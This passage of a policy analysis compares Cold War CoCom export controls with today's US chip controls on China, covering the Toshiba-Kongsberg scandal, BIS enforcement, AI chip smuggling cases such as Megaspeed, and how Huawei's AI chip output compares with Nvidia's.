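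The seller's government also has more freedom now than under CoCom, when an American objection could hold up a Dutch sale until the two governments reached a deal. Today the Dutch government can license an ASML machine for Shanghai without another government's approval, unless the machine falls under American law. Washington exempted Dutch and Japanese exports from its broadest equipment rule in 2024 to encourage cooperation. The MATCH Act could end that exemption, which could force quick compliance but would also give ASML and Tokyo Electron a reason to replace American parts.

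Dassen says the bill would speed up Chinese development of competing machines (Zhang, 2026, *ASML calls US restrictions on DUV sales to China counterproductive*). ASML has an obvious interest in saying so, and Chinese companies were trying to replace foreign equipment long before the bill. But the concern is plausible, because controls that depend on a few suppliers become much less effective once China can make an adequate machine itself. Allies don't control parts for Chinese toolmakers, which makes that easier, so controlling those parts might do more to preserve the suppliers' advantage than stopping sales of older machines.

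The allies also no longer have the say over American sales that they had in CoCom. Critics of the MATCH Act point out that Washington licensed Nvidia to sell advanced AI chips in China and now wants the Dutch company ASML to give up business there. In CoCom, the Dutch delegate could have objected to the Nvidia sale, or agreed to it in return for approval of a Dutch one.

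## Enforcement and evasion

CoCom left enforcement to its members, and most of them assigned few people to it. The committee had a secretariat of about a dozen people and an annual budget of roughly $500,000 (Wrubel, *The Toshiba-Kongsberg Incident*, 1989). The United States now polices most of its chip controls itself, through BIS and the Justice Department.

### Cold War checks on exports

CoCom members relied mainly on paperwork. If a British company sold a controlled computer to a buyer in West Germany, the West German government certified that the buyer would import it and would not resell it without permission. A second document later confirmed that the computer had arrived. This did little to stop sales through neutral non-members such as Sweden, Austria and Switzerland, and it was no help if a company in a member country lied about what it was selling.

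Governments could also keep quiet about a sale. In 1976 an American company, Cyril Bath, applied to sell the Soviet Union ten metal-forming presses. US officials refused at first. They changed their minds because Soviet buyers could get similar presses from France, and asked CoCom for an exception. Investigators found that French exporters had sold their presses without asking CoCom. The French government never admitted this, so CoCom refused the American request. Wrubel writes that the US government usually overlooked such evasions by allies because it feared that pressure might break up CoCom.

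In the United States, the Commerce Department investigated violations of its licences. The Reagan administration added Operation Exodus, in which customs officers searched for illegal exports at ports and could seize shipments. They concentrated on the goods Soviet buyers most wanted and the companies that sold them.

US allies had far fewer people enforcing CoCom controls than the United States did. In 1987, according to Wrubel, the US Commerce Department's licensing office had 488 officials, and more than 100 others worked on licences elsewhere in the US government. Japan's trade ministry had 34 inspectors for CoCom rules, and Norway had six licensing officials.

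### The Soviet programme

The Soviet government had a national programme for acquiring Western technology. According to the CIA's *Soviet Acquisitions of Western Technology and Its National Security Implications* (1982), a state committee for science and technology oversaw the foreign currency that Soviet bodies spent on legal purchases. If the committee could not get something openly, it asked the intelligence services to get it secretly. Some agents looked for single pieces of hardware or blueprints that weapons designers could copy, while others looked for manufacturing and test equipment to put straight into arms factories.

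The KGB set up Directorate T in 1963 to steal foreign technology. By the early 1980s, about 1,000 of its agents were doing this work, including some 60 at the Soviet consulate near Silicon Valley, according to *Hard Then, Harder Now*. A 1982 press report, *Stolen U.S. Technology Boosts Soviet Strength, Report Says*, describes how an American company set up by Soviet agents sent the Soviet Union $10 million worth of equipment for making microprocessors.

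In 1982 John McMahon, the CIA's deputy director, said that "some 75 percent" of the militarily significant Western technology in Soviet hands came from operations by the intelligence services. Admiral Bobby Inman gave a Senate subcommittee a figure of about 70% that May, which covered "clandestine, technical, and overt collection", according to the National Academies' *Scientific Communication and National Security* (1982). Both figures include information that the services collected openly, so neither measures how much the Soviets stole or smuggled.

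Both percentages also cover only what the Soviets obtained, not what they wanted and CoCom blocked, so they are weak evidence of how effective the embargo was.

### Toshiba and Kongsberg

In the mid-1970s Soviet officials tried to buy advanced milling machines from Toshiba Machine, a Japanese toolmaker in which the electronics company Toshiba held 50.8%. Toshiba Machine refused, then saw a French company, Ratier-Forest, apparently fill the order. Time's *Beware of Machines in Disguise* takes this account from an inquiry that Toshiba commissioned from an American law firm. When Soviet officials returned in 1979 and 1980, Toshiba Machine's president ordered the export manager to do whatever it took to win the contract.

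The Soviet navy wanted quieter submarines because an American spy ring led by John Walker had told Moscow that the US Navy was tracking Soviet submarines by their propeller noise. Smoother propeller blades make less noise. A milling machine can cut a large curved blade very smoothly from metal if it controls many axes (the separate directions in which it can move the tool or the workpiece) at once. CoCom banned sales to the Soviet bloc of milling machines with three or more axes.

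The first deal, in 1981, was for four nine-axis machines at $17.4 million, according to King's College London's *The Toshiba-Kongsberg case* (2014). Each was two storeys high and could shape a propeller 30 feet across. Kongsberg Vaapenfabrikk, an arms maker owned by the Norwegian state, supplied the computers that guided the machines and the software for designing propellers. Toshiba Machine told Japanese officials that the nine-axis machines had two axes and were for an electricity company in Leningrad, but they went to a shipyard there. A second deal, in 1983, was for four five-axis machines at $10.7 million.

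Nobody in the Japanese trade ministry questioned the application. Japanese officials say the scheme was discovered because Kazuo Kumagai, who ran the Moscow office of the trading company that had arranged the deal, wrote to CoCom after failing to get money for staying silent. Pentagon officials say they worked it out from a series of clues. The ministry's first inquiry failed because Toshiba Machine's executives all told the same false story and employees burned documents in the factory's furnaces. After the press published the allegations in the spring of 1987, the police questioned employees until the truth came out.

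The criminal penalties were light, though other penalties cost the companies more. By the time the police made arrests, Japan's three-year time limit for prosecuting the machine sales had passed. Prosecutors could charge the company only over the parts and software it had sent later, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Toshiba Unit, 2 Executives Guilty in Export Case*. The court fined the company about $15,700, less than a thousandth of what the eight machines had sold for.

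| Party | Consequences |
|---|---|
| Toshiba Machine | Fine of 2 million yen (about $15,700); one-year ban on exports to communist countries, which Japan later lifted for China; three-year ban on US imports and government contracts |
| Two of its executives | Suspended prison sentences of ten months and one year |
| Toshiba Corporation | Chairman and president resigned; three-year ban on US government contracts |
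| C. Itoh, the export broker | Three-month ban on selling machine tools to communist countries |
| Kongsberg's trading company | Closed by the Norwegian government; three-year ban on US imports and government contracts |
| Kongsberg Vaapenfabrikk | Three-year ban on US government contracts |

*Executive Order 12661* (National Archives, 1988) set out the US bans and allowed exceptions, including some for defence purchases. Galeev and Sastry write that the US fully banned imports of Toshiba products, but the order covered only goods made by Toshiba's toolmaking subsidiary. The parent company kept its $2.3 billion American market after IBM, Apple and other US customers lobbied against a wider ban.

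The harm was harder to establish. Estimates of the cost to the US Navy range from $1 billion to $100 billion, according to King's College London. An American official said that Soviet submarines had become quiet only after the Japanese machines arrived, but US authorities later made conflicting statements about the timing. Soviet engineers had also made their own advances.

Toshiba's employees said they had seen French machines in the Soviet Union in 1983, while installing their own. Toshiba had an obvious interest in saying this, but Norwegian police also reported that French, British, Italian and West German companies had sold the Soviet Union 140 advanced milling machines with Kongsberg controls over ten years, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Illegal Sales to Soviets Probed by Norway*. Some of the machines helped make nuclear arms and submarine propellers. Two of the control systems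 went to China, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Foreign Sales of Technology to Soviets Told*.

French officials played down their country's sales, arguing that the machines were only "slightly above" the limits, that détente had been "in vogue" and that CoCom "did not work very well". But in 1988 they disclosed the arrests of four people, including the president of Forest Line, formerly Ratier-Forest. The case concerned heavy machines that could make aircraft bodies and jet engine blades. Sales of these machines had continued until at least 1986, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. Probing Illegal Exports to Soviet Union*, and a Pentagon official called the case bigger than Toshiba's.

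The scandal made CoCom stricter. Japan raised its maximum prison term from three years to five and planned to increase its inspectors from 34 to 80. Norway increased its licensing staff by about half. But penalties for illegal sales to China could still be very small. In 1988 a Japanese court fined a trading company and its managing director 200,000 yen each for exporting 17.6 million yen worth of computer memory to China, according to the National Academies' *Punishment of Foreign Exchange Law COCOM-related Export Violations*. The trade ministry also barred the company from all exports for a month, which may have hurt it more than the fine.

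### What BIS has to work with

BIS has fewer than 600 employees to write rules, decide licences and investigate violations around the world. Congress gave it about $191 million for fiscal year 2024 and about $235 million for 2026. It posts around a dozen export control officers abroad, and in 2025 one of them covered all of Southeast Asia, where many suspected smuggling routes run. The FBI and the Department of Homeland Security also investigate export crimes, so BIS's headcount understates the total effort.

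BIS has gained some leverage over inspections in China, which Beijing had long restricted. Since October 2022, if a foreign government blocks a check on a buyer for 60 days, BIS can put the buyer on a list that makes American goods harder to get. After another 60 days, BIS can begin moving the buyer to the Entity List. Chinese officials then allowed more visits. But an inspector who finds a server in place cannot tell whether it will still be there a month later, and Galeev and Sastry note that BIS does not know where exported AI chips are.

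Civil penalties can now be much heavier than in the Cold War, mainly because BIS can fine a company twice the value of the deal. The U.S. Code's *Multilateral export control violations* records a 1981 limit of $100,000 for each national-security violation. That is roughly $350,000 in today's money, close to the current flat limit of $374,474. The maximum has therefore barely changed for small sales but is far higher for large ones, as the biggest settlements show.

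| Company | Year | Amount | What it did |
|---|---|---|---|
| ZTE | 2018 | $1 billion, plus $400 million in escrow | Misled officials after an earlier settlement over sales to Iran and North Korea |
| Seagate | 2023 | $300 million | Sold hard drives to Huawei without a licence |
| Applied Materials | 2026 | $252 million | Sent chipmaking equipment to SMIC through South Korea |
| Cadence | 2025 | More than $140 million, with a guilty plea | Sold chip-design software to a Chinese military university |

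BIS charged Seagate with 429 violations. The old limit of $100,000 per violation would have capped its fine at about $43 million. Seagate was fined seven times that, though still well below the statutory maximum of twice the $1.1 billion that the drives had sold for. Applied Materials paid the full maximum, twice the roughly $126 million value of its shipments.

In all four cases, the conduct began before the country-wide chip controls of October 2022. BIS has therefore imposed its largest penalties mostly for breaches of older rules, and it may be years before settlements show how well companies have obeyed the newer ones.

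### Smuggled AI chips

AI chips are easier to smuggle than a two-storey milling machine because they are small and valuable, and companies in many countries may legally buy them. The usual suspicion is that a company outside China buys chips, supposedly for its own data centre, and then sends them on to China. *Hard Then, Harder Now* cites US officials who say that setting up a front company can take only days, while uncovering what it does may take years.

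On 8 December 2025, the day President Trump said Nvidia could sell H200s to China, the Justice Department announced that a Texas company and its owner had pleaded guilty. They had taken part in a scheme to illegally export at least $160 million worth of H100s and H200s. Buyers in China could soon apply to get H200s lawfully, but the change did not excuse earlier sales.

A much larger case followed in March 2026, when federal prosecutors charged a co-founder of the American server maker Super Micro, but not the company itself, with smuggling AI servers to China. Grunewald writes that a Bangkok company, OBON, reportedly received at least $2.5 billion worth of the servers, more than ten times BIS's annual budget. Running them would have taken over 100 megawatts of data centre capacity, and Thailand has only a few hundred megawatts in total. Comparing the orders with Thailand's capacity could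 therefore have raised suspicion.

Prosecutors in Singapore accuse the chief executive of Aperia, an early Nvidia partner in the region, of running a smuggling operation. The executive has pleaded not guilty. Chinese financing documents suggest that Moonshot AI, which makes the Kimi language models, rents banned Nvidia servers inside China, but Moonshot disputes the documents. Grunewald says that in most of these cases, a little-known company ordered many more chips than it had an obvious use for and still received them.

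### Megaspeed

Megaspeed, the Singaporean company that rented Nvidia servers to Alibaba and others, is the best-known case. US officials have not publicly proved that it smuggled anything, and the company denies doing so.

The main steps of the investigation are on record. In a joint statement reported in The Express Tribune's *US confirms probing Megaspeed over chip exports* (2026), the Commerce and Justice Departments gave this sequence:

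- **2024:** The Commerce Department began investigating Megaspeed for possible export violations.
- **May 2025:** It asked Nvidia for records of direct and indirect sales to the company.
- **June 2025:** Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed. American agents inspected the company in Singapore and interviewed Alice Huang, then one of its executives.
- **Afterwards:** The Justice Department took the lead in a criminal investigation.

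On 23 November 2026, BIS put Megaspeed on the Entity List, along with six companies in Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand that it considers affiliates (Stanciuc 2026, *US blacklists Megaspeed*). Officials can list a company without a criminal conviction if they have reasonable grounds to believe that it has acted, or may act, against American security or foreign policy interests.

The evidence of smuggling is weaker. Megaspeed reportedly imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, worth at least $4.6 billion, between 2023 and November 2025. When Nvidia audited the company in late 2025 at the US government's request, it found about 86,000 of the chips and could not find the other 50,000. Two of the eight data centre operators that Nvidia said it had visited told reporters they did not have Megaspeed's servers. The Information, citing people familiar with a related Chinese company, reported that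 Megaspeed had either kept its chips in Southeast Asia and rented them to Chinese customers or shipped them to China.

Nvidia has since said it visited more warehouses and identified "substantially" all of the chips. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, said the company had "counted every one". If so, little would remain of the main physical evidence against Megaspeed, although Nvidia has not said how many chips it found in those warehouses. A count in late 2025 or later cannot show where each chip was before then.

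The delay between the inquiry and the listing caused a political dispute in November 2026, after Nvidia began investigating Jensen Huang over a relationship with a Megaspeed executive. Nvidia's board reinstated him as chief executive on the day of the listing. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that four departments had wanted Megaspeed listed for months but that "commerce has the pen". Commerce denied a report that Bessent had confronted its secretary, Howard Lutnick, about the delay at the White House. Nvidia had stopped selling to Megaspeed 17 months before the listing, so the delay probably mattered most for other suppliers and for spare parts.

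### Smuggling and lawful renting

Even if Megaspeed never sent a chip to China, it rented a great deal of computing power to Chinese companies. Such rentals were generally legal before the November 2026 rule on remote access, unless the owner of the chips was really a Chinese company. It is unclear whether Megaspeed was. Alibaba reportedly lent it money and took its Malaysian business as security. Reporters who visited its Singapore office in 2025 found two employees and heard that most of its directors were based in China. If investigators show that its real headquarters were in China, exporters would have needed licences for its chips from November 2023, and the rentals would have relied on unlawfully exported chips.

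Grunewald estimated in November 2026 that smuggled and remotely accessed chips together probably make up almost half of China's AI computing power. The estimate includes chips in Malaysia or Singapore that Chinese companies rented openly, so smuggled chips alone account for a smaller share.

The estimate is the computing power of smuggled chips and chips that Chinese companies use abroad, as a share of all the computing power available to those companies, which also includes Chinese-made chips and foreign ones bought lawfully. For individual cases, Grunewald draws largely on press reports of court charges, audits, import figures and financing documents. None of these is a direct count of smuggled chips, and different reports may include the same chips. According to one report, for example, Alice Huang helped move about 240,000 banned chips into China, but Grunewald says it is unclear how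 much these overlap with Megaspeed's purchases.

The combined share of smuggled and rented computing power depends on the smuggling estimate, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose Chinese companies have 100 units of computing power, of which 25 are smuggled, 22 are rented abroad and 53 come from other sources. The combined share is then 47%. If the true smuggled amount were 10 units, the total would be 85 and the share 38%. If it were 50, the total would be 125 and the share 58%. Grunewald's earlier work suggests that errors of this size are possible. In 2025 he and a co-author estimated that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand chips were smuggled into China in 2024, with a middle estimate of 140,000.

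The estimate is still informative, because only a very large error would make the two channels unimportant. Megaspeed alone reportedly imported more than three times as many Nvidia chips as Grunewald thinks have reached the mainland under the H200 licences. But Washington can cut off rented chips more easily than smuggled ones, because the rental operators are known businesses that need new chips and spare parts.

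### Comparing leakage across the regimes

The table compares the United States at the end of the Cold War with the United States now.

| Measure | Late 1980s | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Staff | 488 in the Commerce Department's licensing office, over 100 licensing officials elsewhere | Fewer than 600 in all of BIS |
| Largest civil fine for a national-security violation | $100,000 | $374,474 or twice the value of the deal |
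| Longest prison term for a wilful violation | 10 years | 20 years |
| Main threat to a foreign company | Loss of the US market and government contracts for two to five years | Loss of American goods and technology, with no fixed end |
| Large known or alleged case | Eight milling machines, $28 million | AI servers, $2.5 billion |

American penalties are heavier now. Foreign chipmakers also depend on American equipment, so the threat of losing it is more serious for them than a US ban on importing their products would be. But staffing has not kept up with the workload. BIS as a whole is not much larger than the licensing office alone was in 1987, although American trade has grown several times over and the rules now cover many more sales between foreign companies. Better databases make up for some of this.

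The last row doesn't show which regime had more illegal shipments, because officials only know about the cases they find. After adjusting for inflation, the alleged Super Micro shipments were worth more than 25 times the Toshiba sales, but nobody knows what share of illegal shipments was detected under either regime. Suppose officials caught 30 illegal shipments under one regime and 10 under another. If the 30 were half of all illegal shipments and the 10 were one in twenty, the totals would be 60 and 200, and the regime with fewer known cases would have had far more evasion.

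Discovering violations also depends largely on chance. Toshiba's sales may have been discovered only because one man was not paid. When Norwegian police investigated further, a case involving eight machines grew to include 140 others. In the late 1990s and early 2000s, American officials in China visited no factories to check licence conditions on chipmaking equipment, so the small number of violations they found there is very weak evidence of compliance.

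American officials also knew an unusual amount about the Soviet programme because an engineer from Directorate T, code-named Farewell, gave Western intelligence documents on what the KGB had sought and obtained. There is no comparable public source on China's purchases, so some of the best evidence may come from prices. If smugglers could supply as many chips as Chinese companies wanted, a banned server would cost little more in Shanghai than in Singapore. The very high prices that sellers in China asked for Nvidia's Blackwell servers in October 2026 suggest that supply was well short of demand.

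What counts as evasion also depends on the rules. CoCom and ChinCom had long lists of restricted goods, so smuggling ordinary industrial goods could break the embargo in the 1950s. In 2023 a Chinese company could legally import thousands of H800s, which were nearly as capable as Nvidia's best chip. Counting only violations would therefore make the 2022 controls look more effective than they were.

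The amount a buyer needs also affects how hard controls are to evade. Eight milling machines could supply a shipyard with propellers for years, so a single undetected sale could do lasting damage. A company training leading AI models needs tens of thousands of chips, and newer ones every few years. Smugglers therefore have to keep moving large quantities, which gives investigators more chances to notice the orders, the shipments and the electricity the chips use.

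## How officials and analysts have judged the controls

People who call the controls strict usually point to what the rules forbid, while those who call them weak usually point to the chips that still reach China. Both can be right, so a judgment is of little use unless it is clear whether it is about the rules or their effect.

### Officials and lawmakers in Washington

The Biden administration described its controls as a "small yard" of goods behind a "high fence", and Thea Rozman Kendler, an assistant secretary of commerce, called this a "scalpel approach". The range of controlled goods stayed small by Cold War standards but grew every year. A former official told the political scientists Jennifer Lind and Michael Mastanduno, who wrote *Hard Then, Harder Now*, that keeping it small had meant a daily fight with the Defense Department and other agencies.

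The controls were less strict than the slogan "small yard, high fence" suggested. CSIS's *Where the Chips Fall* quotes Gina Raimondo, Biden's commerce secretary, warning companies that if they redesigned a chip to get under the limit, "I'm going to control it the very next day". But BIS had taken about a year to restrict the A800 and H800, and it let Nvidia sell the H20 without a licence for the rest of Biden's term.

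In October 2022 Gregory Allen of CSIS wrote that the United States had begun "strangling with an intent to kill" large parts of China's technology industry. He based this judgment on the combined effect of four restrictions. China could no longer buy the best AI chips. It would struggle to replace them with its own designs, because the leading design software was American and foreign factories could not make the chips. Its own factories were losing access to American machines, and its toolmakers were losing the American parts they needed to build substitutes. Allen accepted that a ban on chip sales alone might help China, since Nvidia's customers would turn to Chinese designers and pay for their improvement. The other three restrictions were meant to stop those designers from making anything competitive.

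Allen's description of the controls as a break with the past holds up well as a judgment of the policy's aim and of how officials would treat license applications. The rules threatened production that Chinese factories had already begun, while earlier officials had mostly tried to keep those factories a couple of generations behind. The description was too strong as a forecast of what China could buy and make. Nvidia was soon selling the A800 in China. Allen thought Washington wanted to shut down SMIC's 14 nm production line, but within a year SMIC was making 7 nm chips for a Huawei phone.

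Levin, Hsu and Cho (2023) went further in *U.S. sensitive technology export controls toward China*, calling the policy the "most stringent" the United States had ever applied to the People's Republic. That is a reasonable judgement about advanced chips since 1971, but it can't be right about the range of goods covered, because American companies could sell China almost nothing from 1950 to 1971.

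Critics in Congress were more concerned with buyers and licences. Marco Rubio, then a senator, wanted a presumption of denial for critical technology going to anyone in China because of Beijing's policy of "military-civil fusion", under which civilian companies share technology with the armed forces. He had some evidence for this worry. In 2015 the United States stopped Intel from selling its Xeon processors to a Chinese military university, but the university got them through shell companies and kept building supercomputers, according to Allen. Any list of selected goods is lax by the standard of Representative Blaine Luetkemeyer, who went much further than Rubio and said, "We've got to stop everything going to China."

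Mike Gallagher, who chaired the House committee on China, said the limits on American investment in China had loopholes big enough for the Chinese navy to sail through. The remark is much quoted, but it was not about the export controls.

The second Trump administration has argued for both tighter and looser controls. It added about 80 Chinese companies to the Entity List in its first months. In November 2026 Kevin Hassett, the White House economic adviser, said Washington would tighten the rules if it confirmed that some of the most advanced chips had reached China, according to an article in the state-run newspaper Global Times (Tao, 2026, *US signals tighter chip curbs as China advances domestic alternatives*).

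The administration argued for selling the H200 partly on the grounds that restrictions can strengthen a rival. *China's AI Chip Deficit*, McGuire's analysis for the Council on Foreign Relations, says officials feared that Huawei was becoming a real competitor to Nvidia. If Chinese programmers keep using Nvidia's chips and software, Huawei will find it harder to win them over.

That would work if Huawei had unsold chips, because Nvidia's return would take customers from it. But if Huawei already sells every chip it can make, H200s simply add to China's total. McGuire thinks production, rather than demand, limits Huawei's sales, and the production figures below support this. So does the administration's own estimate from June 2025, when the Commerce Department said China would make only 200,000 AI chips that year.

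The argument is stronger for software. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, suggests that scarcity pushes Chinese companies to use Huawei's chips, and that they then find faults Huawei can fix. Even so, EconoTimes' *Emily Harding says US chip exports to China need closer scrutiny* (2026) reports Harding, a CSIS analyst, as saying that by November 2026 some policymakers felt misled by the case for sales. Rhodium Group, in *Recursive Self-Denial* (2026), describes a choice between making deals with China and enforcing the controls strictly, and considers a middle path more likely than either.

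### Companies and the Chinese government

The chip industry mainly complains that the controls cover too much and that foreign competitors don't face the same limits. The industry argues that sales in China help pay for research, and that if American companies lose those sales, foreign rivals will get the money, improve their products and eventually compete in other markets too. CSIS's *Balancing the Ledger* accepts much of this and says the loss of market share could undermine American companies over time. Lind and Mastanduno cite the satellite industry as a precedent. Foreign companies avoided American parts because of export rules, and the American share of the world market fell from 63% to 41% between 1998 and 2005.

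Nvidia does not seem to have suffered this way so far. It earned 20% to 25% of its revenue in China before the controls, according to McGuire, but demand elsewhere was so strong that it expected to double its production of AI chips in 2025. Makers of chipmaking equipment have a better case, because they have fewer other customers and their Dutch and Japanese competitors work under looser rules. Levin and colleagues also object to the controls' breadth, but on security grounds, because as the lists get longer, more of the items pose no direct threat.

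The Chinese government objects to the motive for the controls and to their reach abroad. It says the United States stretches national security to cover ordinary trade, and in December 2022 it filed a complaint at the World Trade Organization. The United States replied that the organisation is not the place to judge national security. China also retaliated in May 2023 by barring operators of key infrastructure from buying memory from the American company Micron. That July it began requiring licences for exports of gallium and germanium, two metals used in chipmaking.

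China's complaint about the reach of US controls is weaker now that it uses similar methods. According to Lind and Mastanduno, China has told South Korea not to supply American military contractors with equipment that relies on Chinese rare earths.

### Lind and Mastanduno's lessons from CoCom

Lind and Mastanduno's article, published in 2025, is the fullest argument that the present controls will weaken as CoCom did.

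They first describe the pressure to lengthen any short list of controls. Civilian technology also has military uses, so officials who set out to restrict military goods end up restricting much of the economy. In the 1970s, the Pentagon responded to the Bucy Report by listing 15 broad areas of critical technology. Governments also add controls for foreign policy reasons. Presidents Carter and Reagan used them to respond to the trial of a Soviet dissident, the invasion of Afghanistan and the crisis in Poland. In 2023, the United States put six Chinese aerospace companies on the Entity List after a Chinese spy balloon crossed the country. Politicians can also win votes by calling their opponents soft, which makes officials reluctant to drop controls.

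Longer control lists are harder to enforce, because officials have more license applications to decide and suppliers have more reasons to cheat. China also has ways around the controls that the Soviet Union lacked, such as hacking and renting computers over the internet. Students at Tsinghua University's chip school said they could easily get restricted American design software.

Allies also had more reason to cooperate under CoCom, whose members faced a common military threat and did at most a tenth of their trade with the Soviet bloc. Today the Netherlands faces no direct threat from China, and China is the largest trading partner of Germany, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan. CoCom's members met regularly and followed agreed procedures, whereas Washington now negotiates with each government separately. When persuasion fails, Washington is tempted to use its rules on foreign-made goods. Such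 rules angered allies during the pipeline dispute, and they give foreign companies a reason to do without American parts.

The last step is how the target uses the technology it gets. Installing new equipment put Soviet factory managers at risk of missing their quotas. At one chemical plant, managers made British suppliers rewrite the instruction to open a valve so that it specified both hands and the number of turns. Chinese companies, by contrast, have taken foreign technology and come to lead the world in solar panels and batteries. Lind and Mastanduno think scarcity may even speed up Chinese progress by forcing engineers to write more efficient software. They advise Washington to keep the list of controlled technologies short and not to set up a formal new CoCom.

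The history supports them most clearly on allies. On growing lists the record is more mixed. CoCom once restricted even typewriters, whereas much of the US expansion from 2022 to 2024 was meant to close gaps around the original targets. *Where the Chips Fall* describes one such gap at SMIC, where an overhead track carried wafers between an advanced factory and an older one. An American supplier could sell machines to the older factory, where they were used on advanced chips.

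The claim that China can get the chips it wants also conflicts with the claim that scarcity has made its engineers more inventive. If scarcity has changed how they work, the controls are having an effect. China may well get thousands of banned chips when it wants millions, in which case both claims are partly true. But then Lind and Mastanduno go too far in saying that the controls are failing to hold China back.

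China's skill at using technology makes it harder to contain than the Soviet Union was. But each chip or machine that the controls do keep out probably matters more, because China could have used it. Levin and colleagues point out that refusing technology to a country that could not have used it makes no difference to its progress.

### The case that CoCom worked

Like Galeev and Sastry, Marks (2023) thinks CoCom worked, arguing in *Can Export Controls Win a New Cold War* that export controls played a critical role in the West's victory. As evidence, Marks notes that visitors to Russia after 1989 found a society that looked more like America in the early 1950s, but central planning could have produced most of that backwardness on its own. Philip Hanson, who studied Soviet imports of technology in detail, concluded more cautiously that the embargo was "probably" an important constraint on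 Soviet military development. Levin and colleagues report that even studies designed to find an effect found no substantial evidence of one.

Marks also admits that CoCom's task was easy in one respect, because the Soviet and Chinese governments chose to trade little with the West. CoCom's success would therefore be hard to repeat with China today.

Today's controls have to cover fewer suppliers than CoCom's did, which is a better reason for optimism. Only a few companies make design software and advanced lithography machines, and the world's high-bandwidth memory (HBM) came from three companies in 2023, SK Hynix (53%), Samsung (38%) and Micron (9%). Lind and Mastanduno agree that the industry is close to ideal for this kind of pressure, but they expect the pressure to weaken as China adapts.

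High-bandwidth memory (HBM) has so far been a fair test of controlling a few suppliers. Chinese companies stockpiled more than 10 million stacks of foreign HBM before the restrictions of December 2024 took effect, according to Epoch AI. The group expects the stockpile to run out in 2026, while Chinese manufacturers are only beginning to produce HBM in quantity. The controls did not stop Huawei at once, but they have left it with a shortage that may last for years.

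### Estimates of the American lead over the Soviet Union

The two best-known Cold War estimates are hard to reconcile. Maurice Mountain put the lead over the Soviet Union in electronics at two to five years in 1978. The Pentagon later used the Farewell documents to calculate that the lead in microelectronics had been 10 to 12 years in the mid-1970s and that Soviet acquisitions had cut it to 4 to 6 years by the mid-1980s. The estimates probably compare different things, since a country can build one good chip in a laboratory years before it can mass-produce it.

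Both estimates also came from the Defense Department, which favoured strict controls. Mountain's estimate suggested that the controls were working, and the later one suggested that leaks were doing great harm.

By the Pentagon's figures, Soviet acquisitions shortened the US lead by four to eight years. That seems to contradict the view that the Soviet Union was bad at using foreign technology. Part of the explanation is that military suppliers had priority for money, equipment and engineers, and they used technology much better than civilian factories did. Because Soviet engineers also made progress of their own and some of the acquisitions were legal, four to eight years is better seen as an upper limit on how much smuggling and theft shortened the lead.

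### China's chips since 2022

CSIS's *Securing the AGI Laurel* argues that the present controls are really about AI rather than chips. If so, total computing power is a better test of them than feature size, though the two are linked. SMIC's best process in mass production fits about 113 million transistors into a square millimetre, compared with about 224 million for the TSMC process that Nvidia is using for its newest chips. Epoch AI expects TSMC to keep roughly this twofold advantage until 2030, because SMIC cannot buy extreme ultraviolet machines.

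Huawei is China's leading designer of AI chips. Epoch AI has estimated Huawei's 2026 production, expressing total computing power as the equivalent number of Nvidia H100s.

| Measure | Huawei | Nvidia | Huawei as a share of Nvidia |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI chips made | 1.5 million | 5.9 million | 25% |
| Speed of a leading chip (trillions of 4-bit operations per second) | 2,000 | 13,500 | 15% |
| Total computing power, in H100s | 880,000 | 23 million | Under 4% |
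| Computing power from chips with Chinese-made HBM | About 120,000 | 23 million | 0.5% |

Epoch AI estimated these figures by modelling how much memory Huawei could get from each source and how many chips that memory would supply. The mix of chips is uncertain, but even at the extremes of the model's range, Huawei reaches only 6% of Nvidia's computing power.

Earlier estimates of Huawei's output were far too low. In December 2025 McGuire tested a deliberately high figure of 800,000 chips for that year, four times the Commerce Department's estimate, and Epoch AI now thinks Huawei did make about that many. The comparison with Nvidia hardly changed, however. McGuire's high scenario put Huawei at about 4% of Nvidia's computing power in 2026, close to Epoch AI's figure.

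Huawei's recent output also depended heavily on foreign parts. Its main chip of 2025, the Ascend 910C, used processors made by TSMC and high-bandwidth memory (HBM) from Samsung and SK Hynix. Epoch AI thinks about 430,000 of the chips Huawei makes in 2026 will use leftover or smuggled foreign memory. If Huawei had only Chinese HBM, its computing power could stay at around 1% of Nvidia's through 2028. Smuggling ten times as much HBM as Chinese factories supply would raise that to about 11%.

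Huawei does better on other measures. One version of its newest chip, the Ascend 950, moves data to and from memory half as fast as Nvidia's B300. If it costs half as much, as Epoch AI assumes, the two provide the same memory bandwidth per dollar. Huawei also plans to link 8,192 chips into one system to make up for their lower speed. Its software remains a serious weakness. When DeepSeek tried to use Huawei's chips to train a model, it could not complete a training run even with Huawei's engineers on site.

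Somala and Bye (2026), in *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, expect Huawei to stay about four years behind Nvidia until 2030. But the Ascend 950 already has a TPP of about 8,000, well above the 4,800 at which an American chip needs a licence for China. Under the 1979 Act's test of foreign availability, an American company could have argued that the control was pointless because a Chinese chip was just as good, but it would probably have lost because the test also covered quantity, and Huawei cannot make enough chips to meet Chinese demand.

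Sales figures give a very different impression. Nvidia had about 95% of China's AI chip market in 2022, according to one estimate Allen cites. In autumn 2026, Huawei's Eric Xu said the company's chips were outselling Nvidia's there, according to ServerNews' *Глава Huawei* (2026). Tom's Hardware's *China's homegrown AI accelerators to supply 90% of the country's domestic market* reports a forecast of an even higher share for Chinese chips as a group. These shares show that Chinese companies have taken over much of the market Nvidia left, but buyers could still be badly short of chips, because market share does not measure whether supply meets demand.

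Some Chinese buyers seem to be short of chips. In November 2026 Tencent said its next AI model would be late, and Alibaba said its cloud business would grow more slowly until 2028. Wei Sun, an analyst at Counterpoint Research, blamed the chip controls, according to EconoTimes' *Chinese AI model development slows as US chip curbs tighten* (2026).

Others see more progress than hardship. *The Chip War with China Is Failing* (2026), an opinion piece by Imran Khalid, points out that China's chipmaking equipment industry is maturing. The two views are compatible, since experts quoted in Deccan Chronicle's *US Chip Curbs Threaten to Derail China's AI Labs* (2026) say the controls limit access now and give Beijing more reason to develop its own chips.

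### How much of the gap the controls explain

Measuring the effect of the controls would require knowing what China would have bought and made without them, which the gap between Huawei and Nvidia does not show.

A rough calculation gives a sense of scale. Suppose China had kept buying 20% of Nvidia's output, in line with its earlier share of revenue. In 2026 that would be 4.6 million H100s' worth of computing power, more than five times what Huawei is likely to produce. Several things would change the estimate:

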